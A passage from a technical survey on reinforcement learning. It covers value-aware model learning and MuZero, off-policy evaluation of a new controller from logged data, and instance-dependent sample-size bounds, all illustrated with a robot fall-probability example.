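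The intervals in the table also differ greatly in usefulness. For wlan_dl, nearly 2.5 million runs gave an interval that covers 91% of the possible range, so the factor of 14 compares two methods that both give almost no information. Only five of the nine intervals are narrower than 0.2, and the experiment does not show how many runs the other four models would need for a useful answer.

Kueffner and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2024 paper, have since built a tool for learners who can keep collecting data. It updates its bounds on the values during sampling, without first building an interval model of the whole system, and uses these bounds to decide where to sample next. One of its statistical tests skips the transition probabilities and directly bounds the average value of the next state. In their experiments, the tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than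 the previous state of the art. The test, the intervals that remain valid during sampling and the continuous updates all contributed to this reduction.

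## Models trained only to predict values

A learner can also keep a transition model but train it only to predict the average value of the next state. Individual transition probabilities may then be badly wrong, as long as the errors cancel in the values being computed. This is attractive when the learner cannot store the whole table, for example when a neural network must approximate the 10¹³ probabilities of the running example.

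### A loss that ignores harmless errors

The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. With plenty of data, this minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and the learned rows, a measure that penalises every misplaced probability whether or not it affects a value. In 2017, Amir-massoud Farahmand, André Barreto and Daniel Nikovski proposed value-aware model learning (VAML), which uses a different loss for each state-action pair:

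L(s, a) = max over V in F of ( Σ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) )².

F is a set of value functions that the planner might use, and training minimises the average of L over the pairs in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the example of models that learn to reproduce every detail of an image, including details that have nothing to do with the reward.

The choice of F determines how strict the loss is. If F contains a single function, the model has to get only one number per row right. If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, L is the squared L1 error of the row, and a small loss in every row again requires learning the whole table.

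*Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the KL divergence gives an upper bound on the value-aware loss, so a very good maximum-likelihood model also has a low value-aware loss. A model can have a low value-aware loss and still have a high KL divergence, so the two methods differ most when the model is too simple to closely approximate the true transitions.

The learner usually doesn't know the relevant value functions before it has a model. Farahmand's iterative version, IterVAML (2018), therefore replaces the maximum over F with the current value estimate. Each round fits a model to that estimate, uses the model for one Bellman update, and passes the new estimate to the next round. As *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, a model with zero loss produces the same update as the true system.

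The value-aware loss reduces the capacity a model needs, but it doesn't reduce the data needed if the model can hold the full table. In that case the observed frequencies minimise both losses, and for a value function fixed in advance they already give accurate averages from few samples, as explained in the section on planning.

### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines when two models are interchangeable for a given purpose. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if applying the Bellman update of any policy in Π to any function in 𝒱 gives the same result under both models.

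Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that are equivalent to the true one. For m policies and k functions, none of them a combination of the others, the set has dimension at most

S(SA − mk).

One policy per action is enough to cover all policies, because every policy mixes the same actions, so the running example needs only ten. Each row of the table has 999,999 free numbers, since its entries add up to 1, and each further function fixes one of them. A thousand functions therefore leave about 99.9% of the table undetermined. It takes 999,999 suitable functions to rule out every model but the true one.

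A model that is exactly equivalent to the true system for the functions in 𝒱 is also equivalent for their linear combinations. When the equivalence is only approximate, combining functions can magnify the error. For example, a model that is off by up to 0.01 for V₁ and for V₂ can be off by 2 for 100V₁ − 100V₂.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) drops the functions and requires only that every policy in Π have the same value in the model as in the true system. Many wrong models can meet this requirement even when Π contains all policies, but planning with any of them still finds a policy that is optimal in the true system. The same guarantee holds if Π contains all the deterministic policies. Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break the guarantee, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it.

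How wrong a model's transition probabilities can be while it still predicts values correctly depends on the system. In the earlier example with a million rooms, the policies' values determine the probability of every set of rooms, so only the true row predicts them all correctly. In other systems, some states have equal values, and a model can be very wrong about the probability of reaching each one without mispredicting any values.

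### Two states with the same value

Suppose the robot can take a left or a right route out of the corridor. Either route can end at the dock, at the bottom of the stairwell, or in a storeroom whose door locks behind the robot. The robot earns 1 per step at the dock and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.9 as before.

| | Dock | Storeroom | Stairwell | Value | Fall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
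| Left route | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 8.1 | 0.01 |
| Right route | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 8.1 | 0.09 |

The storeroom and the stairwell both have value 0 under every policy, so a model can merge them into one state, "lost", which each route reaches with probability 0.1. The merged model still gives the exact value of every policy under this reward.

The robot's owner tolerates a fall probability of at most 0.08. Only the left route meets this limit, but the merged model has the same row for both routes. That row implies only that each fall probability lies between 0 and 0.1. Training on more data won't change the model, because its loss is already zero. The recorded trips contain enough information to determine which route meets the limit, but the merged model doesn't retain it.

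The engineer can prevent this by adding to F a function that is 1 at the stairwell and 0 elsewhere, so that merging the two states raises the loss. However, the engineer has to think of the question before training, whereas someone who keeps the data can ask it later.

Grimm and colleagues give an example in which a value-aware model leads to the right decision even though some of its transition probabilities are wrong. A system earns a reward of 1 whenever it enters state 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so they have the same value. The model is so simple that it must assign the same probability to staying in state 1 and to moving from there to state 3. The table shows the transition probabilities from state 1.

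| | Action a: stay, to 2, to 3 | Action b: stay, to 2, to 3 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True system | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Value-aware | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

Only the value-aware model leads to the better action. But it puts the probability of reaching state 2 under action a at 0 instead of 0.4, which would matter if state 2 were a hazard. The maximum-likelihood model gets this probability exactly right.

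### Experiments with limited models

The 2020 paper compares the two ways of training on three tasks: Catch, a game with 250 states in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball; Four Rooms, a grid with 68 states; and balancing a pole on a cart. For each task, the researchers recorded a million transitions under random actions, fitted models of restricted capacity, planned with them and tested the resulting policies in the true system. For Catch and Four Rooms, they restricted capacity by limiting the rank of the transition matrices, which forces rows to share structure. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

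The value-aware models led to better policies in the comparisons the paper highlights, and the advantage was largest for the most restricted models, which supports the claim about capacity. The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of the amount of data, because they always used a million transitions, or about 3,700 per state-action pair in Four Rooms and 1,300 in Catch.

In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues trained 120 randomly initialised models for each of several versions of value equivalence, on a Four Rooms grid with 104 states. Under the strictest version, the models converged to nearly the same point. Under proper value equivalence, they stayed far apart but still planned well. One model made diagonal moves that the real grid does not allow, but these errors cancelled out in the values. When the models' rank was restricted, requiring the right values only for deterministic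 policies gave better plans than requiring them for all policies.

### The link to MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given a model of the rules to plan with. One network turns the current observation into a list of numbers, and another updates this list for each action the program considers. Training adjusts the networks to predict future rewards, values and the program's own choices. The numbers don't have to describe the next screen or board position.

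Grimm and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of MuZero, the squared error in proper value equivalence is at most a constant times the expected loss. A low loss therefore implies a small error, but only for the policy that MuZero currently follows. The constant depends on an assumption about the value estimates: the largest error in any state is at most g times the root-mean-square error over the states the policy visits. If all the error is in a state that the policy visits once in a million steps, g must be at least 1,000.

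Because optimal planning requires the right values for many policies, they added a loss for the values of up to 128 earlier versions of the policy. They tested it on 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames per game and three runs each with and without the loss. Final scores were higher with the loss in 32 games, lower in 21 and equal in four (signed-rank test, p = 0.044). The score rose from 27,530 to 141,725 in Seaquest but fell from 53 to 25 in Robotank. This is fairly weak evidence that the loss improves game scores, and the experiment did not measure whether the model's values became more accurate.

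### Policies that the model was not trained on

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured that accuracy directly. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, with no randomness in any of the environments. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

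For the agent's own policy, predictions one or a few steps ahead were very accurate, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). Errors were larger for other behaviour. Across every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, the model's reward predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agent learned later, except in Breakout, where five steps may be too few to show a difference.

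These errors limit what planning can achieve. Normally, a policy network guides MuZero's search toward promising actions. Without this guidance, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search with the true model. The policy network therefore seems to keep the search among actions for which the model is reliable, as well as speeding it up. The test was harder than ordinary play because He and colleagues also replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random simulated play to isolate the model's contribution.

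MuZero can therefore play well with a model that would be unsuitable for checking a new controller. The more a controller differs from the one that produced the training data, the less reliable the model's prediction of its value. The study covers three simple tasks and the original training method, and He and colleagues caution that models with additional training losses may behave differently.

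### A loss that prefers a model without falls

The training loss can also favour the wrong model when the model itself is random. The value-aware loss compares two averages, but in practice a program often draws one next state from the model and takes one from the data, then squares the difference between their values. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that this sampled loss is not calibrated: even with unlimited data, the model that minimises it can be wrong although a correct one is available. Its expected value is

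(error of the average)² + variance of V under the model + variance of V in the true system.

The learner can't change the last term, but it can lower the middle one by making the model less random.

The original fast action leads to the dock, worth 10, with probability 0.9 and to the stairwell, worth 0, with probability 0.1. The true model has an expected loss of 0 + 9 + 9 = 18. A model in which the robot never falls predicts an average of 10 instead of 9, and its loss is 1 + 0 + 9 = 10. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the model without falls. Averaging several samples from the model reduces the problem but does not remove it. With five samples per comparison, the lowest-loss model still has no falls, and with ten, its fall probability is about 0.056.

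Subtracting an estimate of the model's variance makes the true model optimal again. With two samples from the model, the amount to subtract is a quarter of the squared difference between their values. This takes no extra data from the system, because the learner can draw any number of samples from its own model.

A related problem arises if the same loss also trains the value function, as in MuZero. The loss then pulls the value of a state drawn from the model towards the observed return of a different state that actually followed. Even with a perfect model of the fast action, this loss alone would give the dock and the stairwell the same value, 9. Subtracting the variance doesn't fully solve this because it corrects only the average. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and a separate loss for the value function that compares each state only with its own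 successor.

Both problems come from randomness in the model, whether or not the real system is random. The original MuZero avoids them because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can predict one-step values exactly even in a random system, if states and values vary continuously. The model predicts a single next state whose value equals the true average. For the fast action, that would be a state with value 9, between the dock and the stairwell. Such a model can give the right value, but it doesn't contain the probability of a fall.

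On 1,000 small random systems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the system was almost deterministic. On seven tasks with simulated humanoid and dog bodies, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style method for the humanoid but made little difference for the dog. For the dog, stochastic models did better than deterministic ones even though the simulator is deterministic, so the theory is not enough to decide which kind to use.

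Many recent programs add a second loss that rewards predicting the next state. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) add one in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* because early value estimates are too inaccurate to train a model on. In Voelcker and colleagues' tests, programs needed such a loss to perform meaningfully on the humanoid tasks. But for a deterministic model, predicting the next state can conflict with predicting values. The second loss pushes the model towards the average of the possible next states, and the value of that average equals the average of their values only if the value function is linear in the numbers that describe a state.

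### Why a low loss is not a certificate

VAML and IterVAML both have finite-sample error bounds, but these are hard to turn into a margin of error for a particular model. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) proves a bound for value functions that change little between nearby states. The resulting limit on planning loss depends on three quantities that a user rarely knows: how smooth the value function is, a constant that is proved to exist but not given a value, and how much more often a policy might visit some states than they appear in the data.

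The elementary argument from the section on planning gives explicit numbers for functions fixed before sampling. IterVAML's value estimates depend on earlier data, so the argument applies only if each round uses fresh transitions. With γ = 0.9, reducing an initial error of 10 to 0.05 takes about 50 rounds, and therefore about 50 times as much data as a single round.

The training loss is hard to interpret. If the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, a perfect prediction of 5 has an average squared error of 25, and a prediction of 5.5 has 25.25. That error of 0.5 is the running example's entire tolerance, yet it raises the loss by only 1%. The user does not know that the lowest possible loss is 25, so they cannot tell how much of the loss comes from prediction error.

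The loss is also an average over the data. Suppose one state makes up a millionth of the training data and the model's average next value there is wrong by 10, the full range of values. This error adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared loss, but the predicted value for a new controller that starts in that state is wrong by 9.

A valid check uses fresh data to bound the error in every state. If the model's average of its own value function over next states is within e of the true average in each state, then the model's value for the policy is within γe/(1 − γ) of its true value, or 9e here, by the same recursion as in the simulation lemma. Keeping the total error to 0.5 therefore requires an e of at most about 0.056 and samples from each of the million states. For one starting state, the usual 738 runs of the policy give the same accuracy without the model.

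## Certifying a new controller from logged data

Those 738 runs cannot be collected if nobody may run the new controller. A hospital, for example, cannot try out an unproven treatment rule just to measure how often it fails, but it may have records of how doctors treated earlier patients. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy, the target policy π, from recorded runs of another, the logging policy β. The result is one number about one policy, which is the kind of quantity that takes the fewest runs to estimate by simulation. With logged data, the number of runs needed can be nearly as small or astronomically large, and sometimes no number of runs is enough.

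Suppose a robot makes 50 decisions per run, each between two actions, and the logging policy chose each action with probability 1/2. The new controller is deterministic. Each of its actions leads to a fall with probability 0.001, so it falls in 4.9% of runs. The other action at each decision is equally risky, but the tester doesn't know that.

### Reweighting whole runs

The probability of a particular run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the system's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two products:

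ρ = Π π(a_t | s_t) / β(a_t | s_t).

Trajectory importance sampling multiplies the outcome G of each logged run by its weight ρ and averages the results. As in importance sampling for rare failures, the weights keep the average unbiased. The tester needs to know β but not the transitions, and the number of states does not matter.

The difficulty is that the estimate can have a very large variance. If G is 0 or 1, the mean of (ρG)² under the logging policy equals the mean of ρG under the new one. In the example, a logged run matches the new controller in all 50 decisions with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. A matching run has weight 2⁵⁰, and every other run has weight 0. The variance is therefore about 2⁵⁰ × 0.049, and a standard error of 0.01 requires 5.5 × 10¹⁷ logged runs, compared with about 460 runs of the new controller itself. The probability that a log of a million runs contains a match is only about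 one in a billion. Without a match, the estimated fall probability is 0, which wrongly suggests that the new controller never falls.

Smaller differences between policies only delay the problem. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews an example with two randomised policies. If the logging policy goes right 40% of the time and the target policy 60%, the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.17 per step, reaching about 2,200 after 50 steps and five million after 100.

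A rough model of the system can reduce the variance without introducing bias. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the model's predictions and use the log only to correct them. Working backwards from the end of each run, their estimate at step t is

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t (r_t + D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)),

where ρ_t is the weight of a single decision, Q̂ is the predicted value of taking action a_t and then following π, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the actions π would choose. If the predictions are good, the weights multiply small errors instead of whole outcomes. If they are bad, the estimate is still unbiased, provided that the predictions come from separate data. On a standard task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, with 5,000 logged runs of up to 100 steps, this estimator was more accurate than importance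 sampling in all four comparisons.

The variance remains exponential even when the predictions are perfect, because the weights still multiply the randomness of the system's own transitions. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator avoids exponential variance if the tester assumes nothing about the system and treats the entire history of a run as its state. To do better, the tester has to assume that the recorded state is enough to predict what happens next.

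### Reweighting states instead of runs

In a Markov system, two runs that reach the same state are interchangeable from then on. The tester can therefore join the beginning of one logged run to the end of another at a shared state, so no run has to match the new controller for more than one step at a time.

Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, use this to replace the product of 50 weights. Let d_t^π(s) be the probability that π is in state s at step t, and let r_t^π(s) be its average reward there. Then

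v = Σ_t E_β[ (d_t^π(s_t) / d_t^β(s_t)) · r_t^π(s_t) ].

The observed frequencies estimate d_t^β. The method estimates d_t^π by starting from the initial states and moving forward one step at a time, weighting each logged transition by the ratio π/β for that decision alone.

Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, also drop the remaining weights. They count how often each action in each state led to each next state, then average these frequencies over the actions that π would choose. In the robot example, about half of the robots still standing at any step take the new controller's action. At each step, the tester computes the share of these that stay upright, then multiplies the 50 shares together.

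The table gives the number of runs needed for a standard error of 0.01 in the example, using only the leading term of each variance formula.

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling with one weight per run | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| The same, ignoring decisions after a fall | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Xie and colleagues | 1,340 |
| Yin and Wang | 930 |
| Running the new controller | 460 |

Yin and Wang's estimator is more accurate and more convenient because it does not use the logging probabilities. Suppose a fair coin chose between two actions in each of 1,000 logged trials, and one action was chosen 510 times and always succeeded. Weighting each success by 2, the inverse of the action's probability, and averaging over all 1,000 trials gives a success rate of 1.02. Dividing the successes by the 510 trials that used the action gives exactly 1. For problems with a single decision, Li, Munos and Szepesvári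 (2014) showed in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* that weights based on the true probabilities add an avoidable term to the error.

Such errors build up over 50 steps. If the tester applied Xie and colleagues' formula to the probability of staying upright instead of the probability of falling, the number of runs would rise from 1,340 to about 465,000, even though the two probabilities sum to 1. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues rescale the estimated state probabilities to sum to 1 at every step, which largely removes this problem.

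Yin and Wang's estimate is identical to the plug-in estimate from a learned transition model. Someone with a simulator has no reason to learn the model just to estimate a single failure probability, but when the only data is a log of another policy, learning the model is the most accurate known way to estimate it in a system with few states. The estimate can be accurate even when individual rows of the model are not, because their errors largely cancel, as they do in planning.

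The gain depends on the Markov assumption. As in the earlier example with rooms A and B, the estimate stays wrong if the recorded state leaves out something that affects falls. For systems whose full state is visible only at some steps, Xie and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, multiplying the weights between those steps and starting afresh at each one. In their test system, the full state was visible at every other step, so each product contained only two weights.

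### The smallest possible error

Jiang and Li also derived a limit on the accuracy of off-policy evaluation in Markov systems, using the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators. For n logged runs, in the form that Yin and Wang use,

n · Var(v̂) ≥ Σ_t E_β[ (d_t^π(s, a) / d_t^β(s, a))² · Var(r_t + V_{t+1}(s′) | s, a) ].

The ratio compares how often the new policy and the logging policy take action a in state s at step t. It is large where the new policy often goes and the log contains little data. The second factor, the variance, measures how much chance in this one step affects the outcome. If the action always has the same result, the variance is zero and the step adds nothing, however rare it is in the log. The average over β weights the squared ratio by d^β, how often the situation occurs in the log, so each situation contributes in proportion to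 (d^π)²/d^β.

In the robot example, the ratio is 2 everywhere because the coin picked the new controller's action half the time. The one-step variances under π add up to the variance of the final outcome, p(1 − p) = 0.046, so the bound is twice that, or 0.093, and a logged run gives half as much information as a run of the new controller. In general, if the ratio never exceeds R, the bound is at most R · p(1 − p), and a logged run gives at least 1/R as much information as a run of the new controller.

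Yin and Wang prove that their estimator's mean squared error approaches this bound as n grows. By standard statistical theory, the bound then also applies to biased estimators, so no method can do better in the limit of large n. For rewards of up to 1 per step, Yin and Wang's error is on the order of RH²/n, and Xie and colleagues' is on the order of RH³/n. Xie and colleagues' method also works when there are too many actions to count separately. They conjecture that the extra factor of H is unavoidable in that case, and the question is still open according to the 2025 review.

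Yin and Wang's guarantee applies only when the log is large enough to contain every relevant state-action pair many times. It requires n, the number of runs, to exceed 16 ln n divided by the probability of the rarest such pair. In the running example, a log that covers all ten million pairs evenly at every step would need about 3.5 billion runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound itself, but it affects how many runs are needed through this condition. The robot needs only 930 runs because its decisions matter in only one state.

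According to the review, the learned model can also beat simple averaging when the two policies are the same. If the policy randomises, the share of runs in which it picks each action varies by chance, and the model replaces that share with the known probability. The model doesn't have this advantage if the policy is deterministic.

### Actions missing from the log

No amount of data helps if the log never contains an action that the new controller relies on. Li and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting error for a single decision with average rewards between 0 and 1. Let B be a set of actions, π(B) the probability that the new controller chooses one of them, and q the probability that the whole log contains none of them. In the worst case, every estimator has a mean squared error of at least π(B)² q/4. If the new controller always picks an action that the logging policy never takes,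 this bound is ¼ however long the log is, which is no better than the worst-case error of answering ½ without any data.

Rare actions cause a milder version of the same problem. If the logging policy takes the action with probability 1 in 1,000 on each trial, a log of 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of not including it, and the typical worst-case error is at least 0.3.

Whether a log has enough coverage depends on the new controller. The log can safely omit states that the new controller never visits, and even a large log can be useless if it consists mostly of such states. Yin and Wang's proof assumes that the logging controller β reaches every state that the new controller π reaches, and that the ratio of their action probabilities is bounded.

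When coverage is incomplete, a one-sided bound may still be possible. The review describes a planning method that adds an artificial state with no reward and sends every unlogged action there. For a safety claim, the tester can count every unlogged action as a failure. Suppose the new controller leaves the logged region in 2% of runs and falls in 3% without leaving it. Its fall probability is then at most 5% plus an allowance for sampling error, which may meet a limit of 8%.

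### Large state spaces

In a system with cameras or continuous sensors, no state occurs twice, so counting transitions is impossible. The usual remedy is to describe each state and action with d numbers, called features, and assume the value is a weighted sum of them. For a single decision, the number of samples needed to learn the weights grows only in proportion to d.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that estimating a policy's value from logged data to within a constant error can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of features and H is the length of a run. Estimation therefore fails for long runs, even when the values of every policy are exactly linear in the features and the log covers all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible.

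With d = 20 and 50 steps, the system has only about 550 states, ten ordinary and one special at each step, so its size isn't the obstacle. The special state's feature vector is the sum of ten ordinary ones, divided by √10, so linearity makes its value √10 times that of an ordinary state. One action in each ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so values grow by a factor of √10 with every step back from the end.

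The log contains only ordinary states, and their only rewards come at the last step, where each is +1 or −1. The average of these rewards is 0 in one version of the system and 10⁻²⁵ in the other, where 50 amplifications turn it into a value of 1 at the start. Telling the two versions apart from these rewards takes about 10⁵⁰ samples. A single logged visit to the special starting state would distinguish them, because its immediate reward is 0 in the first version and 0.68 in the second.

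Covering all the features is thus much weaker than covering the states that the new policy visits. In a table without features, this log would have no coverage, and the problem would be unsolvable. Exact linearity makes it solvable in principle, but only with an exponentially large log. The theorem assumes a log of separate transitions. For logs from running one policy, Wang and colleagues prove another exponential bound under a weaker form of linearity.

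They discuss two assumptions that restore polynomial rates:

- **The policies are similar.** At every step, the features that the new policy encounters next must resemble those in the log up to a factor C. The error bound multiplies these factors over all steps. With C = 1.1, the product over 50 steps is 117, but with C = 2 it is about 10¹⁵.
- **The features are complete.** Applying the policy's Bellman update to any linear function, including a wrong estimate, must give another linear function. In the example above, this holds for the true values but fails as soon as they are slightly off, and this is how a small error grows.

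With complete features and good coverage, fitting the values backwards by linear regression has an error of about H²√((1 + χ²)/N) for N logged transitions, where χ² measures how much the two policies' features differ. According to the review, this method gives the same answer as a linear transition model learned from the log, even though it seems to avoid learning a model.

Better coverage alone does not remove the need for completeness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers logs in which no state-action pair is much rarer than it would be under any policy, and a tester who knows only that a given class contains the right value function. In general, these conditions are not enough for efficient learning, even in problems with three steps, and the argument extends to evaluating a fixed policy. Testers can rarely verify completeness from data. Imperfect features often work well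 in practice, but Yin, Wang and Wang list the lack of a satisfactory theory for them as an open problem.

### Lower bounds with a stated confidence

A small average error is not enough to certify a controller. In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh developed a method that uses importance-weighted outcomes to compute a lower bound on a new policy's value that holds with a chosen confidence. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) described the method as the state of the art.

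Ordinary concentration inequalities work poorly here because a few weights can be enormous. For a lower bound, the tester may cap the weighted outcomes at a level fixed beforehand. The outcomes are never negative, so capping can only lower their mean, and any lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. To certify safety, the tester should therefore assign outcome 1 to runs without a failure, because capping weighted failures would make the controller look safer than it is. In the 50-step example, the log almost certainly contains no matching run, so the lower bound on the success probability is 0. This bound is valid but uninformative, whereas the estimate that the robot never falls is wrong.

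With five decisions per run instead of 50, one logged run in 32 matches the new controller's decisions. Suppose the true success probability is 0.95 and the tester wants a 95% lower bound that is 0.05 below the estimate. The tester needs 614,000 logged runs with Hoeffding's inequality, because the weighted outcomes range from 0 to 32, but about 98,000 with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses the empirical Bernstein inequality to decide when a new policy for single decisions is good enough to deploy.

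When a fair coin chose the logged actions and the new controller is deterministic, the runs whose actions match the new controller's choices are a random sample of its runs. The tester can then do even better by discarding the other runs and treating the matches like direct simulation, which takes about 19,000 logged runs. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of runs extends this idea to other policies. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) derive a lower bound for this estimator in problems with a single decision and find it tighter than its main competitors.

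For long runs, the tester needs bounds that use the Markov structure. Yin and Wang split the log into parts, compute one estimate from each and average them. Because the parts are independent, standard inequalities apply. If the log covers all state-action pairs evenly, the error is at most on the order of √(H²SA/n) with high probability, up to logarithms. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) instead collects all value functions compatible with the Bellman equation on the logged data and reports the highest and lowest values among them. With linear features, *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a bound that the tester can compute directly from the log, even if the logging policy changed in response to earlier results.

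Many practitioners use approximate intervals instead of strict ones. *Bootstrapping with Models* repeatedly resamples the log, refits the transition model and uses the spread of the resulting values as an interval. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that people use normal approximations instead. Approximate intervals can be misleadingly narrow, for example when rewards are rare.

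Jiang and Li tested such approximate bounds as a safeguard, keeping the old policy unless a candidate's lower bound was better. With good candidates, the doubly robust estimator led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, under which the safeguard could not accept policies very different from the old one. They also tested candidates designed to be bad, and with 5,000 logged runs and the same degree of caution, the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling.

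### When the log omits the reason for a decision

All these methods assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the logged decisions and their outcomes. Suppose a human operator drove the robot and chose "slow" whenever the floor was wet. The floor was wet half the time, but nobody recorded when.

| Fall probability | Dry floor | Wet floor | In the log | If always used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
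| Fast | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Slow | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

In the log, "fast" looks safer than "slow", although it is seven times as dangerous. The wet floor is a hidden confounder, and a longer log only makes the wrong answer more precise. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) states that without limits on the confounding, the data do not determine the new policy's value. The problem does not arise when a software controller chose the logged actions and the log records all its inputs and random choices.

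The tester can compute a worst-case bound if they can justify a limit on how strongly the hidden factor affected the operator's decisions. In the log, 1% of all runs used "fast" and ended in a fall. If the operator chose "fast" with probability at least m under all circumstances, the true fall probability of "fast" is at most 0.01/m. This guarantees that "fast" meets the owner's limit of 0.08 if m is at least ⅛. Here m is 0, because the operator never chose "fast" on a wet floor, so there is no useful bound. The tester cannot determine m from the log and has to justify it from knowledge of how the operator worked.

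Over many steps, such factors can multiply just as importance weights do. Bruns-Smith (2022) writes in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* that the 2020 method gives informative bounds only if confounding occurs at a single step. The paper derives bounds for hidden factors drawn afresh at every step, and recommends raising the assumed strength of the confounding to see when the conclusion fails. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds ranges of possible values for systems that run indefinitely.

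A worst-case bound computed from estimated transition probabilities also contains sampling error, so it is only an estimate. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) therefore replaces the estimates in its learned model with confidence intervals. This gives a lower bound on the policy's value that holds at the stated confidence for any amount of data. More data narrows the intervals but does not remove the uncertainty due to the confounder.

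## Why some systems need far less data than the worst case

Most of the sample sizes given so far for estimating values are large enough for the hardest system with a given discount factor and number of states, but many systems need much less data. An instance-dependent bound gives the amount of data needed in terms of the particular system's properties, such as how noisy its transitions are and how often a run encounters that noise. Most of these bounds assume a generative model that supplies N samples from every state.

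### Noise weighted by visits

Pananjady and Wainwright (2020), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, studied the plug-in estimate of one policy's value in all states at once. If the rewards are known, the leading term of its error is, up to a constant and a logarithm, the largest entry of

γ(I − γP)^(−1)σ / √N.

P is the transition matrix under the policy, I is the identity matrix, and σ(s) is the standard deviation of the next state's value when the system leaves s. The matrix (I − γP)^(−1) equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, so its entry for s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ in a run from s. Multiplying each state's σ by its expected discounted visits and adding the results gives the discounted sum of σ from the section on planning, here for one particular system. A state whose successors all have the same value adds nothing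 to the sum because its σ is zero.

Suppose a state pays 1 per step, and the system stays there with probability p and otherwise ends the run. The state's value is 1/(1 − γp), which is also the number of discounted visits to it. The next state is worth either 1/(1 − γp) or 0, so the leading term is

γ√(p(1 − p)) / ((1 − γp)² √N).

The table compares two cases with γ = 0.9.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.1 |
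|---|---|---|
| Noise in the transition, √(p(1 − p)) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Value | 5.26 | 1.10 |
| Discounted sum of σ | 8.3 | 0.36 |
| Samples for a standard error of 0.01 | 559,000 | 1,060 |
| Transitions for the same accuracy by direct simulation | 745,000 | 1,060 |

The transitions are equally noisy, yet the first case needs about 526 times as many samples, or 23 times as many if the error is measured relative to the value. Overestimating p by 0.01 raises the value by 0.26 in the first case and by 0.011 in the second, because in the second the error recurs over fewer steps and affects the value less at each step. A tester who relied on the worst-case limit of 22 for the discounted sum of σ would collect about 7 times too many samples in the first case and 3,700 times too many in the second.

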